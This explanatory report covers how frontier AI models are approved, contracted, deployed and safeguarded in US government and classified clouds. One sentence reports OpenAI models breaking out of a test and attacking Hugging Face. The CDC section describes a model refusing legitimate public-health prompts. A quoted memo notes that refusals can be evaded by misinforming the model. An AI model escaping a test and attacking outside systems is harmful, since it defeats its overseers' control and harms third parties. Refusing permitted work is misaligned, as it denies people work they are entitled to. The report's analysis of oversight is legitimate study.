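# Frontier AI models in government, classified and sovereign clouds: who can see, restrict and stop their use

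## What are government, classified and sovereign clouds, and who runs a model there?

A government cloud is a set of data centres that a commercial provider, such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services (AWS), reserves for public bodies and their contractors. A classified cloud is a further set, kept off the public internet, for Secret or Top Secret material. A sovereign cloud gives a state, or companies under its law, control over the data, the staff or the operation. All three now offer large language models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Civil servants, soldiers and intelligence analysts use these models to summarise reports, search records and write code.

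When a member of the public uses a frontier AI model, its developer can usually watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. In a government cloud, another company often runs the model, and in a classified cloud, the developer may not see any prompts. Who can restrict the model in these clouds depends on where it runs and who signed a contract with whom.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. They are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help. Running a model is called inference, in which the chips use the weights to compute an answer to a prompt. Inference does not change the weights, so a prompt has no lasting effect on the model unless someone saves the prompt and later trains the model on it.

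A cloud region is a group of data centres that the provider operates as a unit, with its own services and settings. On Bedrock, the AWS service for running models, a customer's choice about keeping prompts applies only in the region where the customer made it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS also clears each Claude model separately for GovCloud, its US government cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, so a model on sale to the public may not be available there.

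### The American ladder of authorisation

Federal agencies moving to a commercial cloud must use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is part of the General Services Administration. The program is meant to assess a cloud service once, in a standard way, so that many agencies can reuse the evidence. An agency's own system is graded Low, Moderate or High according to how much harm would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. A "FedRAMP High" service has passed assessment against the controls meant for High systems.

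In May 2026 FedRAMP (2026) replaced "authorization" with "certification" and its grades with Classes A to D, with D the nearest to High. The new rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Companies still advertise "FedRAMP High", but the two scales measure different things. A class shows how much evidence the provider has promised to supply, and FedRAMP warns agencies not to read it as a grade of security. A certificate also doesn't give permission to run a system. The agency has to grant the authority to operate and accept the risk itself, because FedRAMP does neither on its behalf.

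The defence department builds on this with its Impact Levels, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). There are four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

| Level | Information | Starting point for assessment | Who shares the cloud |
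|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public, or unclassified and not controlled | FedRAMP Moderate | Anyone the provider sells to, over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate or High, plus defence controls | Mainly US public bodies and their contractors |
| IL5 | Controlled information needing more protection; unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High, plus defence and national security controls | Federal or defence users only |
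| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | As IL5, plus controls for classified data | Users on SIPRNet, the Secret-level network, or other approved circuits |

DISA first decides whether a service is secure enough to hold defence information and, if so, grants a provisional authorisation. An official responsible for the particular mission then accepts the remaining risk and lets the system run. The provisional authorisation covers only that service, and does not automatically extend to the vendor's other services or to software running on an approved cloud. For example, the plan Palantir announced in 2025 to host Claude for Government, Anthropic's packaged product for agencies, relied on Google infrastructure with IL5 accreditation, but Anthropic tells customers that the product is not an IL5 environment.

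DISA's guide only goes up to Secret. Intelligence Community Directive 503, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, governs Top Secret systems in the intelligence agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version in October 2024. Unlike DISA's guide, it has no numbered levels. An authorising official, who must be a government employee, accepts a defined level of risk for a given system on a given network after someone else has assessed the system's security and privacy. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's assessments where they can.

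A single service can hold approvals at every level. By April 2025, Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, was approved for FedRAMP High, Impact Levels 2 to 6, and Top Secret under the directive, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations*.

All of this concerns protecting information. An IL6 approval means that officials trust a service to hold Secret data. It does not determine whether an agency may use the model there to pick targets or sift citizens' records. Anthropic points out that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, and that models are "software components, not cloud services", so strictly the approval does not apply to the model. FedRAMP's criteria for fast-tracking AI products have a similar focus. They include single sign-on, a guarantee that customer data stays separate, and demand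 from at least five large agencies.

Directive 503 comes closest to addressing purpose. ODNI has the authorising official weigh civil liberties and privacy against mission needs, cost and schedule, and the official may attach conditions. But that official works for the agency that wants the system, so the agency is setting any resulting limits on its own use.

Permission to buy a model is separate from its availability in a government cloud. Anthropic still lists Claude on Amazon Bedrock as available at IL5, but a supply chain risk designation bars Claude from direct use in Department of War contracts. This designation is a formal finding that lets a US agency exclude a supplier.

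### Two places to run the model

In 2023 the large models ran only in the commercial cloud, but agencies wanted to use them with data that had to stay in a government cloud. Microsoft connected the two with a network link. An agency kept its application and files in Azure Government and held a second account in commercial Azure. When a user asked a question, the application sent the encrypted query to the model in the commercial region over Microsoft's own backbone, without crossing the public internet.

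The query did leave the government cloud, though, and Microsoft's settings determined what happened to it. Microsoft stated that queries would not remain in the commercial cloud. It also recommended that agencies apply to change the content filters and data logging, so that no log would exist there. The usual filtering and logging applied unless Microsoft approved a change to either, and neither the agency nor OpenAI could give that approval.

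In the other route, the provider installs a copy of the model's weights in the government or classified region that holds the data, and inference happens there. Microsoft did this for unclassified work in 2024. Its *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) announced that agencies could use the service within Azure Government's FedRAMP High authorisation, with IL4 and IL5 following within weeks.

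How isolated the copy is depends on the region. Some IL4 and IL5 customers still connect over the internet. At IL6, DISA requires the whole infrastructure to be dedicated and separate from the provider's other systems, although the equipment is expected to be a near copy of the commercial version. Only a provider under contract to a federal department may offer IL6. People often call such regions air-gapped, meaning that they have no network connection to the outside world. That is a fair description with respect to the public internet, but thousands of people may reach a region over a classified network.

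Copying also changes what an update involves. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August in Anthropic's suit against the Department of War, describes one such deployment. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it hands over the model, and the copy then stays unchanged. Nobody can patch Claude like ordinary software, so improving it means bringing in a newly trained model, which the cloud providers and the department test before operational use. In the commercial cloud a provider can change a filter or swap a model centrally, but an isolated region keeps the old one until somebody inside replaces it.

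Sovereign clouds are defined by whose law and whose staff govern the system, whereas the American levels grade information by its sensitivity. A sovereign cloud may hold ordinary data and may or may not be connected to the internet, and an American company may have built it. AWS, for instance, runs a European Sovereign Cloud as a distinct region and warns that services there can differ from those described in its general documentation. The label alone does not show whether the state controls the data's location, the administrators' employer, the encryption keys or the power to switch the service off. An arrangement may secure some of these without the others.

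### Who has a contract with whom

Four parties can be involved when a government agency uses a model. The developer trains the model. The cloud provider runs the data centres and the service through which users reach the model. An integrator, usually a defence or software contractor, builds the model into a larger system, and the agency uses that system. One company may fill two of these roles. For example, Google trains models and runs a cloud, and Palantir sells software and runs its own hosting environments.

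The most direct arrangement is a contract between the agency and the developer. In July 2025 the defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Smaller purchases often go through a reseller; Anthropic sells to public bodies either directly or through Carahsoft, a distributor that already holds government-wide contracts. The developer that sells a model may not host it. An agency that needs FedRAMP approval depends on a host other than Anthropic, even if it buys from Anthropic, because Anthropic's own API, the interface through which programmers reach its models, has no such approval. Claude for Government runs inside Palantir's FedRAMP environment.

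An agency can also pay for the model through its cloud bill. AWS or Google charges by the amount of text processed, under its own pricing terms, and has a separate agreement with the developer. The developer may have no contract with the agency.

The chain of suppliers is longest when the model is part of an integrator's product. In November 2024 Palantir announced that defence and intelligence customers could use Claude within AIP, its platform for connecting AI models to an organisation's data. Palantir hosted Claude in an environment accredited at IL6, and AWS supplied the underlying cloud. Here the agency contracts with the integrator, which deals with the developer and the cloud provider.

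This arrangement was central to the Anthropic case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes the department's memorandum on the company's risk, which located Anthropic's terms of service in an "existing contract with our Prime contractor". The court also writes that the department's "platform partners" had agreed to the usage policy. At least on that route, the department gave the model its instructions, but other organisations had accepted Anthropic's rules.

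Official requirements pass security duties down such a chain. DISA requires a cloud provider or integrator acting as prime contractor to ensure that its cloud subcontractors keep their authorisations for the length of the contract, and losing one can be a breach. No such authorisation backs a developer's rules on use, which bind the agency only if every contract in the chain passes them on.

### Three layers of safeguard

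The court's account of the commercial version of Claude separates three kinds of protection, and the distinction serves for other developers' models too.

During training, the developer rewards some responses and discourages others, so the finished model tends to decline certain requests and follow instructions as the developer intended. This trained behaviour is stored in the model's weights, so it is present wherever the model runs, including in an air-gapped region. It is a tendency, though, and the model can still refuse a request it should accept or accept one it should refuse.

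Live monitoring is done by software separate from the model. A classifier, which is a smaller program, scores prompts or answers for signs of misuse, and the system may then record the score, alert a person or block the exchange. Copying the model's weights to a new region does not copy this software, so somebody has to install it there, decide whether it may intervene, and read what it records. The version of Claude built for national security users has a limited form of monitoring that logs risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

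The company that monitors a model's use may not be its developer. In 2023, for example, Microsoft controlled the filters and logs. The developer may still receive customer data, because AWS has a Bedrock setting, compulsory for certain models, that lets it keep customers' inference data and share it with the model's developer.

The usage policy is the developer's written list of what customers may and may not do. The developer can negotiate it with each customer, and it can include distinctions that would be hard to make in software, such as whether the subject of surveillance is an American. But it depends on the customer's compliance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's policy for defence work was "a purely contractual limit", and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see the department's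 use.

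## Which frontier models run in US government and classified clouds?

By December 2026, US agencies could use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on sensitive unclassified data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also available in clouds for Secret and Top Secret material. Military staff were using xAI's Grok on at least one classified system.

Most of the public record consists of vendors' announcements, which can suggest wider access than agencies have. An authorised service may lack the newest model, and an agency may have access to the cloud without an agreement to use the model. The table gives the earliest published date of approval or availability, and a recent model where the vendor has named one.

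| Supplier | Unclassified (up to FedRAMP High or IL5) | Secret (IL6) | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | OpenAI models since August 2024; GPT-5.6 since September 2026 | OpenAI models since February 2025; GPT-5.2 since January 2026 | OpenAI models since January 2025; GPT-5.2 since January 2026 |
| AWS | Claude and Llama since 2025; OpenAI and Nvidia models since June 2026; also Amazon Nova and Grok | Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon Nova Lite since November 2025 | Claude since January 2025 |
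| Google | Gemini on GenAI.mil since December 2025; Claude on Vertex AI | Gemini by May 2025 | Gemini by May 2025 |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | Grok on GenAI.mil since August 2026, and in AWS GovCloud | Agreement of May 2026, with no start date | Agreement of May 2026, with no start date |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Agencies first got access to OpenAI's models in 2023, through a link from Azure Government to Microsoft's commercial cloud. In May 2024, Microsoft put GPT-4 in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud for the defence department to test. DefenseScoop, a defence technology news site, reported that the model was not accredited for wider use at the time.

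The same outlet dates the service's FedRAMP High authorisation to August 2024. Microsoft's own account, in Phillips's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025), dates it to September, along with IL4 and IL5. Top Secret authorisation followed on 16 January 2025. Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced that 26 more products, including Azure OpenAI, could operate under the intelligence agencies' Directive 503, and named GPT-4o as an available model. DISA granted IL6 in early February, according to Phillips, although Microsoft did not announce it until April. Top Secret approval could come before Secret approval (IL6) because the two follow separate processes.

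In January 2026, Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026) announced that GPT-5.2 was available in both classified clouds. On 9 September, Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced that the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability) was available in the unclassified Azure Government.

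Older models stay in service alongside them. Microsoft's retirement schedule keeps GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model, in Azure Government until October 2027. Commercial Azure customers can use GPT-6 Astra, according to StorageReview's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra Hits GA in Microsoft Foundry*. An agency that uses OpenAI models in Azure Government may therefore be running one well behind those available to the public.

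OpenAI also sells to agencies directly. ChatGPT Enterprise received FedRAMP Moderate authorisation in April 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026). All staff at the Department of Health and Human Services can use several GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise.

### AWS and Anthropic

AWS launched Bedrock in its Top Secret cloud with the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). The launch was on 13 January 2025 (AWS News Feed, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, 2025), three days before Microsoft announced its own Top Secret authorisation.

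In June 2025, Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced that Claude 3 Haiku and the original version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were approved for unclassified use in GovCloud at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. Analysts in the Top Secret cloud had already had access to a better version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for five months. AWS's *Accelerating government innovation* announced the same approvals for Llama, Meta's family of models with downloadable weights.

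Amazon Bedrock reached the Secret region last, on 22 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). It launched there with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, a version for national security customers, and Amazon's own Nova Lite. Anthropic now lists only its Gov models for classified use on Bedrock, and says Claude for Government is in a classified pilot. Anthropic still offers Claude in the Secret and Top Secret regions, although the Department of War has been removing Claude from its own systems.

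GovCloud started with models from few outside developers and now has models from many. On 25 June 2026, AWS's *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 approval for those models. AWS also lists Grok. It has brought the Claude range up to date too, adding Claude Opus 4.8 in mid-2026, and AWSInsider (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 5 arrived in July. A model in GovCloud may still lack IL5 approval, because AWS clears models separately.

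AWS is also giving more users access to classified clouds. In June 2026, it launched a Secret cloud for industry's classified work and offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel (2026) in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*.

### Google and xAI

Google serves customers with classified work through Google Distributed Cloud, an isolated system that can run in Google's data centres or near a military operation. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced in 2024 that the system could host Secret and Top Secret missions for the intelligence agencies, and Top Secret missions for the defence department. The system received IL6 authorization in May 2025. Palmer (2025) wrote in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* that Gemini was available at both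 IL6 and Top Secret.

Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, includes "Gemini Pro" and "Gemini Flash" at IL6. It gives no version numbers, so it doesn't show how closely the classified copies match the public ones.

Gemini's availability in Google's cloud left open whether the military could use it there. In 2026, Google was reportedly still negotiating with the Pentagon to deploy Gemini in classified settings (Tom's Hardware, *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, 2026). The talks covered extra racks of processors and the first use of Google's own AI chips in such settings.

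The reports about OpenAI also seem to conflict. In February 2026, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that Claude had until then been the only model available in the systems that handle the military's most sensitive work. Read literally, that is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's announcement a month earlier that GPT-5.2 was in its Secret and Top Secret clouds, or with Palantir's early adoption of Azure OpenAI in both. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported more narrowly that Anthropic was the only original partner for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, with models integrated into classified workflows. This probably resolves the conflict, since OpenAI's and Google's models could have been available in accredited clouds, perhaps to other agencies, without being part of the systems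 that commanders used.

xAI entered the classified market through an agreement with the department, which a defence official confirmed to Axios in February 2026. Its names are confusing. SpaceX now includes xAI, as Senator Warren's office's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes, and the department calls the supplier of its Grok product Starshield AI. By September, users of Maven, Palantir's military software for bringing intelligence together and planning operations, had tried both Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. They found Grok "way faster" than ChatGPT or Claude, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes. Michael had helped to sign up the other suppliers and was defending the move away from Claude, so this is weak evidence about the models'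 quality. It does show that Grok was running there.

### How long a public model takes to arrive

GPT-4o received Top Secret authorisation 248 days, or about eight months, after 13 May 2024, the date Microsoft gives for its first version. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached AWS's Top Secret cloud 83 days after Anthropic released it on 22 October. Counting from the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release in June 2024, the delay was almost seven months.

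| Model | Public release | Government cloud | Arrival | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Azure Top Secret | 16 January 2025 | 248 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | 22 October 2024 | AWS Top Secret | 13 January 2025 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | AWS Secret (Gov version) | 22 November 2025 | 54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | Azure Secret and Top Secret | 15 January 2026 | 35 |
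| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise (FedRAMP Moderate) | 10 July 2026 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna | 9 July 2026 | AWS GovCloud | 24 August 2026 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Azure Government | 9 September 2026 | 62 |

The start date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the date in its model identifier, which is listed in Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*. For GPT-5.2, it is Microsoft's version date. Amazon put all three GPT-5.6 models on commercial Bedrock on 9 July. In August it added Terra and Luna, but not Sol, to GovCloud, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

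The delay before models reach classified clouds has clearly shrunk, from eight months to five weeks for OpenAI's models on Azure. The drop is partly due to a difference in what Microsoft needed to do. In 2024 it was seeking approval for the whole service, and GPT-4 had already been in the Top Secret cloud for testing. By January 2026 the service had its approvals and Microsoft only had to add a model. Microsoft also says that customers' requests for faster access influenced "an accelerated release timeline". Four classified cases from two providers are too few to establish a normal delay.

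More sensitive clouds don't always get models later. GPT-5.6 took 62 days to reach the unclassified Azure Government cloud, while GPT-5.2 took 35 days to reach the Top Secret cloud. The fastest route was OpenAI's own product, where agencies got GPT-5.6 one day after its public release.

A short delay gives agencies better models but leaves less time to find faults in public use before a copy goes into an isolated region, where it is harder to replace. In one unclassified example, health department staff received the GPT-5.6 models in late July 2026, the same month that GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

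### Defence contracts and the classified networks

The department's direct relationship with these developers dates mainly from July 2025, when it awarded Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The combined $800 million is a ceiling, and actual spending may be lower. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the department did not specify the missions.

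On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight signatories:

- SpaceX
- OpenAI
- Google
- Nvidia
- Reflection
- Microsoft
- Amazon Web Services
- Oracle

The announcement first listed seven companies, and Oracle joined within hours. The list did not include Anthropic, the only company from the July 2025 awards whose model was already in the department's classified workflows.

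Michael described the eight signatories as a mixture of open-source developers, proprietary developers and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS, so the agreements do not amount to eight new models on classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) cites a spokesperson who said that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The department gave no start dates or dollar amounts, and DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were authorised to deploy.

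The agreements cover IL6 and "Impact Level 7". DISA's guide has no level 7, but Breaking Defense calls it a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop says it covers Top Secret and other highly sensitive information.

The department said it signed so many companies to avoid depending on one. Michael told reporters that by 10 September about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Claude and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said all the work on Maven had moved "months ago".

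### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is a separate, unclassified platform that runs at IL5. The department launched it on 9 December 2025 for a workforce of about three million, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first product.

OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's enterprise AI portal. In June the company expected it to debut in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT and Grok joined the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Claude, but dropped it during the dispute with Anthropic.

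OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform in February as "used by 3 million" people, which is the department's entire workforce. The department counted just over 1.3 million users in May. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million by 2 July, and *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the department still gave the figure as 1.7 million when it added those two products. That is a little over half the workforce, and all of these users joined before ChatGPT or Grok was available on the platform. The May figure counts people who "have used the platform", which would include someone who tried it once.

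### What people use the models for

The reported work on GenAI.mil is mostly paperwork. The department presents ChatGPT there as a tool for document-heavy planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. The department suggests Grok for market research before purchases and for managing supply chains.

Users disagree about how much the platform helps. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring in work unless they have run it through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems, and complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil. The department said in May that its users had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents". Either access varies across the department, or the official and the department mean different things by "agents".

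Vendors describe intended uses of AI in the classified clouds more often than actual ones. AWS suggests drafting intelligence reports, writing software and searching an agency's own databases. Microsoft's suggestions include checking code for vulnerabilities and sorting reports of events from open sources. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted after the May agreements that it was unclear how the department would use the new tools. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects much of the benefit in the classified clouds, too, to come from forms, briefing papers and talking points.

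Some reported uses are closer to combat. Phillips describes a defence contract under which Scale AI and Microsoft are building tools to summarise information and draft operations plans and orders for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Axios reported that the military used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid on the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but did not report what the model did. In May, Breaking Defense relayed reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that was not yet available to the public, despite the administration's attempt to ban the company from government work.

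In October 2026 the department also launched a pilot to use AI in its classification processes and in handling sensitive military information, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). In a memo, the department blamed "dysfunction" that endangered its mission on outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying material.

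## How do government versions of the models differ from the public ones?

Some of the models in these clouds are the public ones, and others are versions that the developer made for government customers. The word "version" can cover small or large changes. A company may simply move its public model into an approved cloud and sell it as a product with different features. It may change the filters around the model, or the standing instructions that its software adds to each prompt. If it trains the model further, this changes the weights, and the model may refuse different requests. Further training matters most in an isolated region, because a copy of the weights includes the trained behaviour but not the filters.

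Developers have usually trained refusal as an all-or-nothing choice. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model learns to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent. To move the boundary between the two, a developer trains the model on more examples, rewarding it for answering requests it was previously rewarded for refusing.

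### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a family of models, separate from the Claude for Government product. The defence department began using Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners in March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic announced the models that June and restricted them to agencies working in classified environments.

Anthropic said it had built the models using feedback from government customers. They are better than the standard models at understanding intelligence and defence documents, at interpreting cybersecurity data, and at languages and dialects that matter to national security. They also "refuse less when engaging with classified information", which is the only one of these changes that loosens a safeguard.

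Anthropic did not explain why a standard Claude model would refuse classified material. A likely reason is that a document with Secret markings pasted into a public chatbot is probably a leak. On a classified network such markings are routine, and a model that refuses documents bearing them is of little use to an analyst. If Anthropic changed only how the model handles classified material, Claude Gov is no more likely than the public model to help with harmful work.

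Anthropic's wording could also describe a broader change in what the model refuses. Its usage policy for defence work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and a model could only be useful for those tasks if it did not refuse them. The announcement gave no refusal rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the model's refusals changed.

Anthropic said that the models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but published no results with the claim. The same tests may also need different criteria for passing, because helping with a cyberattack is a failure in a public model but may be the intended behaviour in one for a customer whose policy allows such attacks.

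Claude Gov depends more on trained behaviour than the public model does. Its monitoring cannot block anything, so training is the only one of Anthropic's own technical safeguards that can stop it from answering.

### ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government

The evidence suggests that ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's product on GenAI.mil, differs from public ChatGPT more as a product than as a model. In February 2026 OpenAI promised the department a "custom version" of ChatGPT, with safeguards "at the model and platform level". But two days later *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the military would get the same ChatGPT as everyone else, with the standard guardrails.

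Both accounts could be right if "custom" refers to the hosting and data handling. Work on a version for controlled unclassified information began that same month, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). When the product arrived in August, the Department of War described "a familiar commercial experience" built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular task. The launch announcement did not mention refusals or safety testing. OpenAI could also have changed the model in the six months after Albergotti's report.

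xAI has made larger claims for its government models and given less detail. xAI called the systems it was supplying to GenAI.mil "specially designed" for military and national security users. In announcing Grok for Government, xAI also offered custom models for national security to "specific customers", so the Grok that most defence staff use may not be the most heavily adapted one. The features that the department advertised, which the Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quoted at the launch, include a choice of reasoning modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks". None of these requires a change to the weights. There appears to be no public account of safety testing on the government version.

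Albergotti's sources described a change to the models themselves. They said Google and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause and "even removed some model-level restrictions". The report does not identify the restrictions, and the companies did not immediately respond to it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) makes a similar charge, that other developers had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" for national security work. OpenAI named no company and was defending its own deal against criticism, so its charge adds little support to the anonymous reports.

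### What the Pentagon asked OpenAI for

An "any lawful use" clause stops the developer from objecting to a lawful task, but the model may still refuse it. The Pentagon tried to deal with this in its contract with OpenAI. One amendment, P00003, lists the testing, evaluation and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines them as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept reported this in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), using documents it obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

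OpenAI and the Pentagon deny agreeing to this. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the department had proposed the phrase in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the executed contract does not include it. But The Intercept had requested only executed contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that this version was not the final one. When The Intercept published its story in September, the government had promised the correct document but not produced it.

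OpenAI's account confirms that the Pentagon asked for minimal refusals. Whether OpenAI ever agreed will stay uncertain until the signed amendment is public. The Pentagon's denial is narrower than OpenAI's. Its spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract, which would be true even if a contract had once included the phrase and a later amendment had replaced it.

A later amendment, dated 27 February, extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out all the text under it. OpenAI said the next day that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, and that it would not remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Those statements would still allow OpenAI to supply a model trained to refuse somewhat less often than the public version.

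It is unclear what "minimal refusal rates" means, because the released text does not specify which prompts are counted. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model". A milder reading is that the model rarely refuses legitimate requests from analysts. A rate near zero would show that the model will do almost anything only if the test prompts also included requests for forbidden work.

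The Pentagon's four July 2025 contracts, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas that include intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The department may give the companies test datasets for defence tasks and briefings on its missions, which they can use to develop their products. A developer can therefore learn which refusals get in the department's way even if its contract has no clause on them. The Intercept found the request for minimal refusals only in OpenAI's documents, but the government had heavily redacted many of the more than 400 pages.

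### The refusals at the CDC

An agency can want fewer refusals for reasons unrelated to weapons or surveillance. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using a commercial Claude model that refused some of its prompts. The court attributed the refusals to the CDC's use of the general model instead of a specially tailored Claude Gov model.

The court's account of the episode does not include the prompts, but given the CDC's work, they may well have concerned dangerous pathogens. An epidemiologist and somebody planning an attack could use exactly the same words to ask how a virus evades a vaccine. A developer that serves the public must respond without knowing which of them is asking. For the most dangerous subjects, it may decide to turn away many honest people to stop a few others. At the CDC, nearly everyone who asks has a good reason,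 so the same policy hinders public health work and prevents very little harm.

Anthropic said that once it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission and expertise. The fix took some time. An email in the court record, from an exchange that began only in December 2025, describes the issue as "almost resolved". It is unclear what Anthropic changed. If a separate classifier had blocked the prompts, the CDC could have been exempted from it, but if the refusals came from the model's training, the CDC would have needed different standing instructions or another model.

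The government later cited the episode against Anthropic in court, although the judge found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with the outcome. Anthropic would have found it harder to start the repair on a classified network, because it cannot see the prompts there and would have had to wait for the customer to complain.

### What a trained refusal can and cannot judge

Trained refusals suit an isolated region because they work without a log, a network connection or a reviewer with a security clearance. The agency also has no separate program to switch off. But the model can judge a request only from the text it receives, and it usually cannot check any claim in that text about who the user is or why they are asking.

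According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an internal memo leaked in March 2026 that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human is in the loop, or whether the data it is analysing comes from Americans or foreigners. He added that a user can often get round a refusal by "just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". A request to rank the vehicles in an aerial photograph, for example, can be worded the same way whether an officer will review the list or a drone will act on it.

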